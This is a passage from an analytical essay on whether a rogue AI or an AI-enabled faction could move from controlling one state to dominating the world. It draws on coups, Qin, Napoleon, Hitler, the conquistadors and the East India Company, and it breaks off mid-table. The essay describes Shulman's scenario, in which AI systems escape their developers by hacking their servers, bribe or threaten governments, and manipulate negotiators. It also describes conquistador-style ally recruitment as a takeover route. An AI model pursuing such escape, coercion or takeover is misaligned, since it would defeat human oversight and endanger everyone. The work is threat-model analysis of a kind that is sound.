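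As news of the coup came in, India put its forces on high alert and Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee called an emergency cabinet meeting. The signs of control that had secured the coup inside Pakistan made India's army readier to fight. India had tested nuclear weapons in the same month as Pakistan, so Musharraf could not simply threaten it into obedience. Khan describes the rivalry continuing for the next decade as both countries built up their forces.

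The weapons did make an invasion to restore Sharif very dangerous. A captured arsenal can protect a junta from its neighbours without making them obey. It didn't free Musharraf from outside pressure, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 he dropped Pakistan's support for the Taliban because the United States demanded it.

### Nine seizures

Since one coup does not spread across the border, someone who wanted to take over the world by this method would have to repeat it. Consider only the nine nuclear-armed states, and suppose that an attempt in each has a 50% chance of success. This is far too generous for countries like the United States and China, but it keeps the sum simple. If the attempts are independent, so that the result in one country makes no difference to the chances in any other, the probability that all nine succeed is

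0.5⁹ = 1/512 ≈ 0.2%

If the attempts are perfectly linked, so that they all succeed or all fail, the probability is 50%, about 250 times higher. Other success rates show how much depends on the link:

| Chance of success in each state | All nine succeed, if independent | All nine succeed, if perfectly linked |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | one in a billion | 10% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 50% |
| 90% | 39% | 90% |
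| 99% | 91% | 99% |

Even a small chance that the attempts are linked can greatly raise the probability that they all succeed. Suppose each of nine attempts has a 50% chance of success, with a 10% chance that one shared weakness decides them all together and a 90% chance that they are independent. The probability of nine successes is then about 5%, and nearly all of it comes from the shared weakness. Someone estimating the risk would learn more by asking whether such a weakness exists than by refining the odds for any one country.

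The attempts could also depend on one another without any physical connection between the nine states. For example, an AI system might have a new way of winning over military commanders, and nobody knows whether it works 95% of the time or 5% of the time. If the two are equally likely, the chance of success in any one state is 50%, but the chance of success in all nine is about 32%, because a method that works well in one state works well in the others. The 0.2% figure is right only if the true success rate is known to be 50% and the attempts are independent.

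Dependence between the coups can also work against the plotters, because a coup in one country puts others on their guard. India's alert in 1999 is a small example. If the first seizure cut the chance of success in each of the other eight states from 50% to 25%, the probability of taking all nine would fall to about one in 131,000. Plotters would therefore want to strike everywhere at once, but they would then need people or machines in position in nine countries without any government noticing.

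Coups in several countries also don't add up to a takeover unless the same actor commands the winners. Soldiers took power in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger between 2020 and 2023, and the three juntas later formed an alliance. Observers often describe coups as contagious, though Singh called this a myth in the title of a *Journal of Democracy* article (mentioned in Democracy Paradox, 2022). Even if the earlier coups encouraged the later ones, they produced three military rulers with separate armies.

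## What happened when rulers who had seized one state attacked the others?

Napoleon Bonaparte and Adolf Hitler each took one state and then tried to conquer others by war. After years of victories, both lost to coalitions. The kings of Qin, a state on the western edge of ancient China, succeeded, conquering their six remaining rivals between 230 and 221 BC and founding the first Chinese empire. Most people who seize a state never try anything so ambitious. Some are still fighting for control at home, like the Bolsheviks, who took Petrograd within days in 1917 and then spent years fighting for the rest of Russia.

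### Napoleon's coalitions

Napoleon took power in a coup on 9 and 10 November 1799. He planned it with Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, one of France's five ruling directors. Napoleon's brother Lucien presided over the lower house of parliament, and when the deputies objected, soldiers drove them out of the chamber. The coup put Napoleon in charge of about 25 million people and an army that the Revolution had remade through conscription and promotion by merit. France was already at war with Britain and Austria and had annexed Belgium, so he inherited a war of expansion.

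Other states resisted, but seldom all at once. Prussia stayed neutral in 1805 while Napoleon beat the Austrians and Russians at Austerlitz. It fought him the next year without Austria and lost most of its army within weeks. Russia then allied with France. Austria fought again in 1809, without Russia or Prussia, and lost again. The political scientist Hui, in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), argues that Napoleon several times turned most of Europe against a single isolated enemy. She thinks that by 1810 he was on the verge of conquering Europe as Qin had conquered China.

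Two years later Napoleon invaded Russia with about 600,000 troops, half of them from allied states, and lost most of them. Prussia and Austria, which had sent contingents, then changed sides. Britain, which Napoleon had never managed to invade, had the money to pay for other countries' armies. The coalition against him took Paris in 1814 and beat him again at Waterloo in 1815.

Scholars disagree about whether balancing by the other powers defeated Napoleon. Some say that they balanced only weakly and that he ruined himself by expanding too far. Hui replies that anyone who wants to rule everybody must sooner or later attack neutrals and allies, so some overexpansion is part of the attempt. That seems right to me, and it applies to any would-be conqueror of the world. Countries that stay neutral or join the winning side early still have to give up their independence eventually, and the conqueror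 has to hope that they do not all resist at once.

### Hitler and the richer coalition

Hitler attempted one coup, in Munich in 1923, but it failed and he was imprisoned. Ten years later President Paul von Hindenburg lawfully appointed him chancellor. Within two months the German parliament passed a law that let his cabinet legislate without it, and when Hindenburg died in 1934 Hitler also took over the presidency's powers. This kind of takeover isn't a coup under Powell and Thyne's definition, but it gave Hitler command of the whole state.

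The state Hitler took over had a large industrial economy but a small army, which the Treaty of Versailles limited to 100,000 men. He therefore needed several years to build the force he wanted, and his neighbours could have stopped him far more easily in those years than later. They let him send troops into the Rhineland in 1936, annex Austria in 1938 and break up Czechoslovakia. The Soviet Union went further and divided Poland with him in 1939, a clear case of bandwagoning, or joining an aggressor for a share of the spoils. By the summer of 1940 Germany had defeated France, and Britain was the only great power still fighting it.

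The economic historian Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, divides the war into two periods. Until about the start of 1942, surprise, speed and fighting skill let Germany and Japan inflict huge defeats on a richer set of enemies. After that the war became one of attrition, and the side with more output and more people could replace its losses and afford its mistakes. How much richer the Allies were depends on whom one counts:

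| Comparison | Allied GDP as a multiple of Axis GDP |
|---|---|
| Britain and France against Germany, Italy and Japan, 1938 | 0.7 |
| The same powers with their lesser allies and colonies, 1938 | 1.4 |
| All the territory each side controlled in 1942, at its 1938 output | 1.3 |
| The great powers as they lined up in 1942, at 1938 output | 2.4 |
| The same great powers, at 1941 output | 2.0 |
| The same great powers, at 1944 output | about 3.1 |

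The book gives the last ratio as 3.3. In *Economics of WW2*, a web page with the book's data, Harrison reports a spreadsheet error in the Soviet figures. Correcting it lowers the ratio to about 3.1.

The third row shows roughly what the Axis governments hoped to gain by taking over foreign economies intact. In practice, output fell wherever they conquered. The French economy shrank every year under occupation, while American output nearly doubled between 1938 and 1944. From 1942 to 1944, the Allies made at least 2.5 times as many weapons as the Axis in each broad category of ground and air munitions, and five times as many tanks.

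Economic size explains less about the eastern front, where Germany came closest to winning. The Soviet and German economies were about the same size before the war, and by 1942 Germany had a substantial advantage. Poor countries had usually collapsed under attacks on the scale of Germany's, and Harrison treats the Soviet Union, which did not, as an exception.

The war is also weaker evidence for balancing than it looks. The coalition that beat Hitler was twice as rich as his own even in its worst year, but its two largest members joined only when they had no choice. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and in December, after Japan bombed Pearl Harbor, Hitler declared war on the United States. A more patient conqueror might have kept one or both of them out longer.

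### How Qin conquered six states

Qin's kings inherited the throne rather than seizing it in a coup, and their conquest of the other states took several reigns. The case is therefore evidence only about expanding from one state to many.

Qin was initially a weak state, and its neighbour Wei took a lot of land from it between 419 and 385 BC. From 356 BC Qin's rulers copied and extended reforms that other states had tried. They gave land to every registered man and taxed nearly everything above subsistence. They conscripted all men, rewarded victory with land and honours, and punished desertion with torture or death. They also replaced aristocratic officials with a hierarchy that ran from prefectures down to individual households, which let the court mobilise almost all of the country's resources.

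Hui counts 161 wars involving a great power from 656 to 357 BC, of which Qin started 11. From 356 to 221 BC, Qin started 51 of 95 such wars and won 47 of those 51. Alliances responded to its wars of expansion only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the other three defeated Qin but not badly enough to stop its rise.

By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory in the system. It had taken this land piece by piece, nearest first, but in 236 BC it changed its approach. The strategist Li Si warned the king that the other states might recover and form another alliance if Qin went slowly. Han fell in 230 BC, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, Yan in 222 and Qi in 221.

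### Why balancing failed in China and held in Europe

The six states knew about balancing. Diplomats began proposing a *hezong*, a union of the weaker states against Qin, in the 330s and 320s BC. But the six also wanted one another's land. The diplomat Zhang Yi told Qin's king not to worry about the union, because "even blood brothers fight over money". The six fought among themselves in 27 of the 95 great-power wars after 356 BC, and Qin often invaded a state that was already fighting another.

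For a long time it was unclear which state the others should unite against. Until 288 BC the state of Qi was stronger than Qin, and in 284 BC an alliance crushed it. The states had balanced against a strong power, as expected in theory, but in doing so they removed Qin's most powerful rival. By the time Qin was clearly the main threat, most of the other states were too weak to do much about it.

Qin also used deceit to break up alliances. In 312 BC it offered Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon an alliance with Qi, but handed over only six when Chu agreed. In 247 BC an alliance commanded by a single general, from Wei, pushed Qin's army back to the Yellow River. Qin bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king dismissed him, the alliance dissolved, and no later alliance was effective.

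Hui gives most weight to Qin's administration, because it let Qin add the resources of conquered states to its own. Suppose that Qin has a strength of 2 and each of its six rivals has a strength of 1, so that together they are three times as strong as Qin. If Qin gains the full strength of each state it conquers, it has 5 against the remaining 3 after three conquests. If its conquests add nothing, it is not stronger than the surviving states combined until it has conquered five. A conqueror that can tax and conscript the people it defeats therefore leaves the other states much less time to unite against it. Qin could do this partly because the defeated states already had officials and tax registers, which it could use to govern them as prefectures. It also killed captured soldiers in large numbers so that its enemies could not rebuild their armies.

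Most European kings were worse at conquest than Qin. For much of the early modern period, the rulers of France and the Habsburg lands paid for their wars by borrowing at ruinous rates and selling public offices, and they relied on mercenaries. Their armies mutinied when the money ran out, and their conquests seldom lasted. The French Revolution ended many of these practices, which is why Napoleon conquered so much, but Hui thinks it came too late. Napoleon's new methods alarmed all the other states at once, whereas Qin's reforms had looked for decades like a more thorough version of what its neighbours were doing.

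Napoleon invaded Russia with 600,000 men, half of them from allies, who later deserted him. Qin attacked Chu with an army of the same size drawn entirely from its own people, although France may well have had more inhabitants than all the Chinese states combined. Because Napoleon needed the countries he defeated as allies, he could not destroy their armies, and Prussia and Austria rebuilt theirs and marched on Paris.

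According to Hui, the Axis powers of the Second World War were as ruthless as Qin but met much stronger balancing from other states. She thinks the outcome could have been different and warns against treating it as a law of politics.

Qi Haixia disputes part of this explanation in *Balancing in Ancient China*. The other states did try to balance against Qin, as they had successfully done against the states of Wei and Qi, and domestic reform alone cannot explain why they failed. Qin's diplomacy made the difference. Qin allied with distant states while attacking near ones, and it kept its rivals from seeing it as a threat that would unite them all.

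Hui describes the same diplomacy at length, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis, but it still matters to anyone trying to stop a conqueror. If Qin won mainly because it could absorb what it conquered, its rivals needed their own reforms decades in advance, but if the main reason was that they misjudged Qin, they needed to recognise the danger while they were still strong enough to act.

### How often one power comes to dominate

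Two failures in Europe and one success in China are too few to show which outcome is normal. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) examined more cases in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*. The theory predicts that no state will lastingly dominate many others, because the others will arm or form alliances against any state that threatens to. Scholars had built the theory almost entirely on modern Europe, so the team wrote eight case studies from elsewhere, covering more than two thousand years. They include the Middle East under Assyria, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China before and during Qin's rise, the Americas and early modern East Asia.

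The prediction failed. The companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth 2007), reports that the outcome in its cases "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". It classes a system as hierarchical when one state dominates most of it politically and militarily, which requires much less than a world takeover. Rome easily qualifies, even though it never subdued the Parthian Empire to its east or most of the German tribes to its north.

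Their explanation of why balancing fails is close to that of Hui, who wrote the chapter on China. Each state would rather leave the resisting to others. States near the rising power may prefer mild submission to the risk of destruction, while distant ones may join it for a share of the gains. Several states may look threatening at once, and governments often resist reforms that would hurt powerful people at home.

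Two other factors they discuss are especially relevant to a world takeover: administrative capacity, which determines how much a conqueror gains from each victory, and whether new powers can enter from outside. Conquerors in Europe repeatedly ran into large states at the edge of the system, above all Russia and later the United States, which they had not been able to subdue. A contest for the whole world would already include every country, so if the existing states failed to stop a would-be ruler, no new power could arrive to help them.

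Daniel Nexon reviewed four books on balance-of-power theory, including the companion volume, and also concluded in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009) that the evidence rules out its stronger versions, though a weak one might hold. Chan, in *Looking for Balance*, adds that neither major nor minor states have tried to balance against the United States since the Soviet collapse left it with unprecedented supremacy. This is a reason not to assume that other countries would automatically unite against the leader in AI. But the United States was not trying to abolish other states, and they might have behaved very differently if it had been.

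The eight cases may overstate how common domination is. Historians pay particular attention to Assyria, Rome and Qin because empires arose there, much as the record of coups comes mainly from places where plotters thought they had a good chance. Still, one unified system is enough to refute the claim that a system of many states cannot be unified.

### Barnett's argument from how power is usually spread

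Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economics, uses different comparisons to argue that a takeover is unlikely. In an outline for an essay criticising the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, Barnett looks at wealth among individuals, power among nations and revenue among businesses. In each case a few actors have far more than the rest, but a single one rarely has more than about 80% of the total. Barnett therefore argues that we should start by assuming it is unlikely that a single AI, or a unified group of AIs, could easily take over the world.

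Barnett presents this as a starting point that more specific arguments could shift, and considers several. One is that AI systems might coordinate so well that they would act as a single agent. Barnett replies that their coordination would probably improve gradually, so people would see power concentrating and could respond before it went too far. Barnett also accepts that revolutions are a relevant comparison, and tentatively puts the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at about 10%.

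This is a sensible starting point, and it puts the burden of proof on people who expect a single winner, but its usefulness depends on the comparisons. Laws forbid firms to seize their competitors by force, so firms' shares of revenue are weak evidence about a contest in which force is allowed. Someone who replied to Barnett asked why the list left out the power of different biological species, among which humans are overwhelmingly dominant.

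The choice of date matters as well. Hui dates the ancient Chinese system from 656 to 221 BC. In about nine-tenths of those 435 years, no state held half the territory, and an observer might have concluded that one state was unlikely ever to rule them all. By Barnett's stricter standard of 80%, the observer would have had warning only in the last few years.

Barnett describes these distributions as roughly Pareto distributions, which can range from fairly equal to extremely unequal. If the second of 193 states has half as much power as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, the strongest state has about 17% of the total. For it to have 80%, power would have to fall so steeply with rank that the second state had only about a seventh as much as the first. Power among states today is far less concentrated than that. But the dispute about AI is largely over whether AI could make the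 distribution that steep, and the present distribution can't settle it.

There is another reason why one state may end up ruling the others even if each attempt will probably fail. By Hui's account, five Chinese states made bids for domination before Qin, one of them twice, and all six bids failed. Suppose that every bid had a one-in-seven chance. The probability that at least one of seven would succeed is

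1 − (6/7)⁷ ≈ 66%

Somebody can try again after a failed bid because many states remain, but a successful bid removes the states that would have resisted the next one. The Qin dynasty collapsed in 206 BC, only fifteen years after the last conquest, but the Han dynasty that followed rebuilt a unified empire using Qin's system of government.

### A lead that nobody has had

Regional systems of states have been unified before, so the existence of many separate states does not guarantee safety. But Qin's conquest of its six rivals does not show that one state could conquer the world. The seven states had perhaps 20 million people in total, Qin's armies could march to every rival, and no rival could destroy Qin's cities after losing the war. Qin also took 135 years from its first reforms to its last conquest, while an AI state with a temporary lead might have only months or years.

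Nobody has ever subdued the world, which is fairly good evidence that a conqueror with ordinary advantages won't. Napoleon had better armies than his enemies and Hitler had a head start in rearmament, but neither advantage was enough to subdue even Europe. Spain's conquests in the Americas went further with fewer soldiers, though with a great deal of help from local allies.

History provides almost no evidence about how a conqueror with a large general lead in AI would fare, because no such conqueror has existed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that such a lead would be enough to subdue every other state, and then learns that no one without it has ever done so. They would have expected to learn this whether or not the lead is enough, so their estimate should stay at about 50%.

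Earlier technological leads can partly substitute for the missing evidence, to the extent that they resemble a lead in AI. For example, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it never tried to use them to subdue all other countries, so even this case does not show whether an attempt would have worked.

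## Can a small force win many states by recruiting allies among them?

Qin already had one of the strongest armies in China when it began to divide its rivals. But in the sixteenth century, a few Spanish and Portuguese expeditions started with almost no military strength, and two of them toppled empires because most of the people fighting on their side were local. If an AI system could recruit allies in the same way, the division of the world's forces into many separate armies might even help it, since each army would be a possible ally.

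### Three small expeditions

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, makes this argument in a February 2020 AI Impacts post, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He thought people were wrong to assume that an AI would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined before it could take over, and offered the three commanders as counterexamples.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. He allied with some of the peoples he met, entered the island capital, Tenochtitlan, and took its ruler, Moctezuma, hostage. When a Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The people of Tenochtitlan drove him out in the summer of 1520. He came back the following May with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and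 200,000 local warriors, and the city fell in August 1521.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, just as a civil war was ending. He captured the winner, the emperor Atahualpa, in an ambush and gave orders through him for months before killing him. The capture was more like a coup than a conquest, because it gave Pizarro control of an office that people were used to obeying. He then ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake the capital.

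Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. His enemies had gunpowder too, and in several battles they had more of it. Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513, but his assault that March on Aden, which controls the entrance to the Red Sea, failed, and he never took the city. His career shows that a small force can hold valuable points among much larger states, but not that it can subdue those states.

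Kokotajlo thinks better technology partly explains the Spanish conquests but was not enough on its own. 500 local warriors probably would not have taken over Mexico even if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it. Kokotajlo guesses that the other factor was cunning gained from experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could copy Cortés.

Later in 2020, Kokotajlo's talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* described conquest as mostly a matter of persuading people to obey you. The conqueror becomes a Schelling point, an option people choose because they expect others to choose it, and each victory brings in allies for the next battle. Cities choosing whether to side with the conqueror are playing the same coordination game that decides coups, where the players are army units.

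Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian and that his cases prove nothing about AI. The cases are also a selected sample. When an audience member asked about conquistadors who failed, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander whom Cortés defeated on the coast, later led about 300 men into Florida, and only four survived.

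### Whose war was it?

Historians of Mexico now give the Spaniards a much smaller role in the defeat of the Aztecs. According to Oxford University Press' *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021), they made up less than 1% of the attackers during the siege. Most of the rest were Nahuas, who shared a language with the Aztecs, and many were Aztec subjects. The local allies also lost far more people, 20,000 compared with 450 to 860 Spaniards, according to New World Encyclopedia's *Battle of Tenochtitlan*.

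The most important ally was Tlaxcala, an independent state and an old enemy of the Aztecs. Its army first attacked Cortés. HistoryNet argues that withdrawing was his best option, but he had defied his superiors and would probably have faced execution, so he stayed and fought. When the Tlaxcalans joined him, they added 10,000 to 20,000 warriors to his 500 men. Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire* suggests that they saw the Spaniards as one more force that could help them get what they wanted, and did not suspect them of wanting to dominate the whole region. The American Historical Association's *The Reconquest of Mexico* recounts that after the Spaniards fled Tenochtitlan in 1520, Tlaxcalan leaders took them in and planned the return with them.

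The Mexican historian Navarrete (2021), in *Cómo funcionaba la coalición interétnica que conquistó México-Tenochtitlan*, doubts that Cortés commanded this coalition. Cortés depended on his allies for food and for everything he knew about local politics, which reached him through his interpreter Malintzin. He wanted to attack Tenochtitlan directly, but his allies proposed or imposed a series of long campaigns to strip the Aztecs of their tribute-paying towns first. These campaigns gave the allies friendly governments in those towns but destroyed the tribute network that Cortés had hoped to take over intact. On this account, he had no great advantage in cunning, and Kokotajlo's second factor looks weak. Kokotajlo anticipates this objection and argues that it would strengthen his conclusion, because the Spaniards would have won with an even smaller advantage.

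Some Mexican cities bandwagoned with the Spaniards, siding with them only while they seemed to be winning. At the end of June 1521 the Aztec defenders captured 68 Spaniards and executed them on the main temple, and tens of thousands of allied warriors went home. They returned in July, when the defenders were starving and in retreat. Tlaxcala, however, was balancing. It joined the Spaniards, a weaker newcomer, against the Aztecs, the strongest power it knew, and so gave the eventual conqueror an army.

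A newcomer can tip a war while contributing little of the strength needed to win it. Suppose the dominant state has a strength of 10 and three resentful neighbours have 3 each. Their combined strength is only 9, so they stay quiet. If a newcomer with a strength of 2 joins them, the alliance has 11 and can win. But once the dominant state is defeated, the newcomer has a strength of 2 and its allies have a combined strength of 9.

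The Spaniards were in roughly this position in August 1521. About a thousand of them were in Mexico, and Texcoco and Tlaxcala were better placed to control the region. Campaigns in and around the old empire lasted another 26 years, still with far more local soldiers than Spanish ones. In Peru, Spain did not secure control until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

### Smallpox

In the comments under Kokotajlo's post, Matthew Barnett objected that disease had destroyed these empires, and that technology and strategy had mattered relatively little. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac in about 1526 and then his heir, and Pizarro exploited the civil war over the succession that followed. Barnett also pointed out that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases, until the late nineteenth century.

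Kokotajlo answered that no epidemic had helped Albuquerque, and that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had seized Moctezuma and allied with Tlaxcala. He argued that even if disease had cut the defenders' strength by 90%, a force that beat an opponent 10,000 times its size would still have beaten one 1,000 times its size. Barnett thought a society that loses 90% of its people loses nearly all its ability to act together, so its strength falls much further than its numbers. Kokotajlo briefly added a caveat about "times of chaos & disruption" to the post, then withdrew it after reading three histories of the conquests.

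The timing of the epidemics supports Kokotajlo's view in Mexico and Barnett's in Peru. In Mexico smallpox killed the Spaniards' allies as well as their enemies, so it does not easily explain why one group of Mexican cities defeated another. But it helps explain how the Spaniards later came to dominate the cities that had fought beside them, since local populations kept shrinking while ships kept bringing more Spaniards, most of them immune.

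### A company with an Indian army

The English East India Company, founded in 1600, was mainly a trader for its first century and a half. In 1757 its commander Robert Clive won the Battle of Plassey after Mir Jafar, who led much of the Bengali ruler's army, agreed to change sides. Eight years later the company gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, the richest province in India, and could spend the money on soldiers.

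By the early nineteenth century the East India Company had 250,000 soldiers, the vast majority of them Indian, according to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*. The company's three armies had grown from a total of about 18,000 men in 1763 to about 154,000 in 1805, according to the encyclopedia article *Indian Army*.

Expansion was still slow. The company fought Mysore on and off from 1767 to 1799, the Marathas from 1775 to 1818 and the Sikhs from 1845 to 1849. By the mid-1850s, almost a century after Plassey, it governed two thirds of the subcontinent. It supervised many of the remaining states through "subsidiary alliances", under which princes kept their thrones and armies but gave up much of their independence.

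The Marathas, a confederacy that had once controlled about three quarters of the subcontinent, had the best chance of stopping the British. Pemble's *Resources and Techniques in the Second Maratha War* compares the two powers at the start of the nineteenth century to finalists in a knockout contest. The Marathas had earlier helped the British defeat another rival, Mysore, by fighting beside them.

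The Marathas then failed to unite against the British. Cooper's *The Anglo-Maratha Campaigns and the Contest for India* describes how the confederacy's nominal head, Baji Rao II, feared two of his own princes, Sindia and Holkar, and signed a treaty for British protection. He apparently meant to use the British for a while and then crush them. Sindia fought the British in 1803. Holkar stayed out, apparently hoping the two sides would exhaust each other, and the British fought him the following year.

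The museum credits the company's victories partly to better weapons and training. Cooper rejects that explanation for 1803 because Sindia's regular battalions were often indistinguishable from the company's in uniform, drill and ethnic origin. He puts more weight on the competition to pay and keep soldiers. If he is right, matching an attacker's technology is not enough to protect states that cannot act together.

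A recruited army can also turn on its employer. In 1857 much of the company's Bengal army rebelled and came close to ending British power in India. The British survived partly because many other Indian soldiers stayed loyal, but the company lost its right to rule.

### Shulman's offer to the states that are behind

In Carl Shulman's version, AI systems use the same method but offer a much larger bribe. He described it on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), and cited writing on the conquistadors by an OpenAI employee, evidently Kokotajlo. His scenario starts after the AI systems have escaped their developers' control by hacking the servers they run on.

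If the United States and its allies lead in AI, the misbehaving systems could approach North Korea, Russia or China and ask for workers and sites to build robots and server farms that the systems would control. In return, they would hand over the technology the country needs to catch up. Some of the benefits would be immediate and easy to verify. A government that hesitated would know that the leading powers were pulling further ahead, or that another country might take the deal.

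States that refused would face threats. Shulman imagines an AI with biological weapons that could kill most people, which would let it negotiate with the nuclear powers as an equal. It could offer protection to those who surrendered, or threaten to assassinate individual leaders. It would also need fewer allies than Cortés did, because it could quickly make them much stronger. Shulman compares this to the American-led invasions of Iraq, where he recalls casualty ratios of about 100 to 1, largely because one side's weapons were accurate. Human factions pursuing their own interests would then do much of the work of subduing humanity.

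Patel objected that no government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army, and he hoped this was true even of China and Russia. He conceded that an AI might get around this by posing as a human group, such as a Japanese crime syndicate that wanted to rent servers.

"One might hope that," Shulman replied. But the AI systems could argue that they had never elected the officials who claimed authority over them, that they bore humanity no ill will, and that treating their helpers well afterwards would be easy. They could combine these arguments with the threats and with stolen information about the people they were negotiating with. Shulman imagines a negotiator far better than the best humans, with much more data about the other side. Patel then gave the example of Lyndon Johnson, who spent decades persuading segregationists that he was their ally and, as president, did more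 for civil rights than almost anyone.

Shulman's most important point is that somebody else may accept. Suppose 21 governments receive the offer. Accepting has a cost of 6, because it brings technology but also a serious risk of losing everything later. Refusing costs nothing if all the others refuse too, but it costs 10 if any of them accepts. A government that gives each of the other twenty a 5% chance of accepting, independently, will put the chance that at least one does at

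1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Refusing then has an expected loss of 6.4, so the government accepts, even though it thinks each of the other governments is very likely to refuse. If it had put each chance at 4%, the combined chance would have been 56% and it would have refused. These numbers are invented, but they show how a small increase in suspicion could break a common front. Patel's objection has to hold for every government that receives the offer.

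Besides accepting or refusing the offer, however, governments can publish it, and the strongest can threaten to bomb any server farm built under such a deal, which would make accepting riskier. If one government accepted, the AI systems would gain a base in that country, but they would still have to deal with the others to complete a takeover.

### When a settlement fails

Shulman's scenario depends on deals. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses James Fearon's 1995 bargaining model of war to examine when humans and AI systems could make deals. In the model, two sides, A and B, dispute resources worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, and the war destroys a share *d* of the resources. Fighting is therefore worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B.

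If *p* is 50% and *d* is 20%, each side expects 0.4 from a war, so both would do better with any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. The width of this range always equals *d*, the amount that a war would destroy. This is why most disputes between states never become wars.

There is no room for a deal when the two sides disagree too much about who would win. If A puts its chance at 70%, it will want at least 0.56. If B puts its own chance at 60%, it will want at least 0.48, and the two demands add up to more than there is to share. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between humans and AI systems, because nobody has seen a war of this kind, test scores are a poor measure of fighting ability, and many people may assume that machines could never win.

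A deal can also fail when both sides agree about the odds, because one side is growing stronger. Suppose humanity has a 70% chance of winning today but will have only a 20% chance in a few years. War today is worth 0.56 to humanity and 0.24 to the AI systems, so both would gain from a deal that permanently gave humanity 0.6. But in a few years the AI systems could break the deal, and humanity would have to accept as little as 0.16. If humanity expects that, it may choose to fight now. Goldstein argues that AI makes this problem severe because its capabilities may jump suddenly and AI systems may improve themselves.

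He adds that a war between humans and AI systems would be hard to limit. Human enemies often spare each other's cities because both have cities to lose, but AI systems might have nothing comparable to lose.

Goldstein restricts the model to AI systems about as powerful as humanity, since a vastly stronger one would have little reason to bargain. He also mostly treats humanity as a single party, while Shulman's AI systems bargain with one government at the expense of others. Suppose two states and an AI system are dividing the same resources, and any two of them can defeat the third. If the states agree to take half each, the AI can offer one of them 60%. The other state can then offer that state 70%. A better offer can break any agreement in this game, including one between the two states to stand together against the AI.

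But the offer of 0.6 is worth having only if the AI will still honor it after the other state has lost. By then the AI will be stronger and its former ally will face it alone, so the ally should value the offer at whatever it could still enforce. If a government thinks this far ahead, the bargaining model supports Patel.

Shulman's deal avoids this problem to the extent that the AI delivers its side of the bargain first, or that the government is too frightened to care about what happens later. Baji Rao II needed troops immediately to protect him from Sindia and Holkar, and he worried less about what the British might do in ten years.

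### What modern states have that Tlaxcala lacked

Atahualpa seems to have known nothing about the fall of Tenochtitlan when he agreed to meet Pizarro eleven years later. A modern government would hear about a similar attack within hours, which would make it much harder to repeat the same trick on one country after another. Faster news would do less to stop an attacker from recruiting allies. Tlaxcala and its neighbours, who allied with the Spanish, shared a language with the Aztecs but had decades of reasons not to trust them.

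Knowing how these alliances ended may not keep modern leaders from repeating them. The Marathas had watched the East India Company for nearly half a century after Plassey, yet Baji Rao II still thought he could use it and then discard it. Today's states distrust one another at least as much. Russia might see an American lead in AI as a more certain danger than a rogue AI that offered to end that lead, just as Tlaxcala preferred an unknown newcomer to the Aztecs.

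Copying an attacker's technology is a better defence now than it was in 1519. The Aztecs could not make steel or breed horses in two years, but a state can steal an AI model's files or hire away the people who built it. A government could also take what the AI offered, learn from it and then break the deal.

Whether an ally could leave the alliance depends on whether it could understand and run the technology without the AI. The Tlaxcalans could have abandoned the Spaniards at any time, because they had their own weapons and supplied the Spaniards with food. A government whose drones, factories and communications all ran on the AI's software might no longer be able to leave.

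## Could the leading AI state outgrow all the others?

Past conquerors needed wars or allies, and usually both, but a country whose economy grew much faster than everyone else's might need neither. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, suggests that the leading AI country might eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. He counts this as a route to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. The post is openly speculative, but it makes the clearest argument for how seizing one state could lead to dominating the rest.

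### Why the larger economy might pull away

Economies have recently doubled about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative size never changes. The American economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, and at equal growth rates it would still be eight times as large in a century.

Davidson expects this pattern to break once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. At present a country can invest its output in machines but cannot manufacture the people who run them. If robots did the work, investment would produce more labour, the extra labour would raise output, and the country could invest that output too. The growth rate would then rise as the economy grew, which is known as superexponential growth. Davidson illustrates it with this equation:

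Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is the number of years since then and *k* is a constant. Under this equation, an economy's growth rate is always *k* times its current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

Suppose *k* is 0.001 and two countries start with outputs of 30 and 20. After 30 years the larger one has 30 / (1 − 0.9) = 300, and the smaller has 20 / (1 − 0.6) = 50.

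| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share | Yearly growth rates at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 60% | 3% and 2% |
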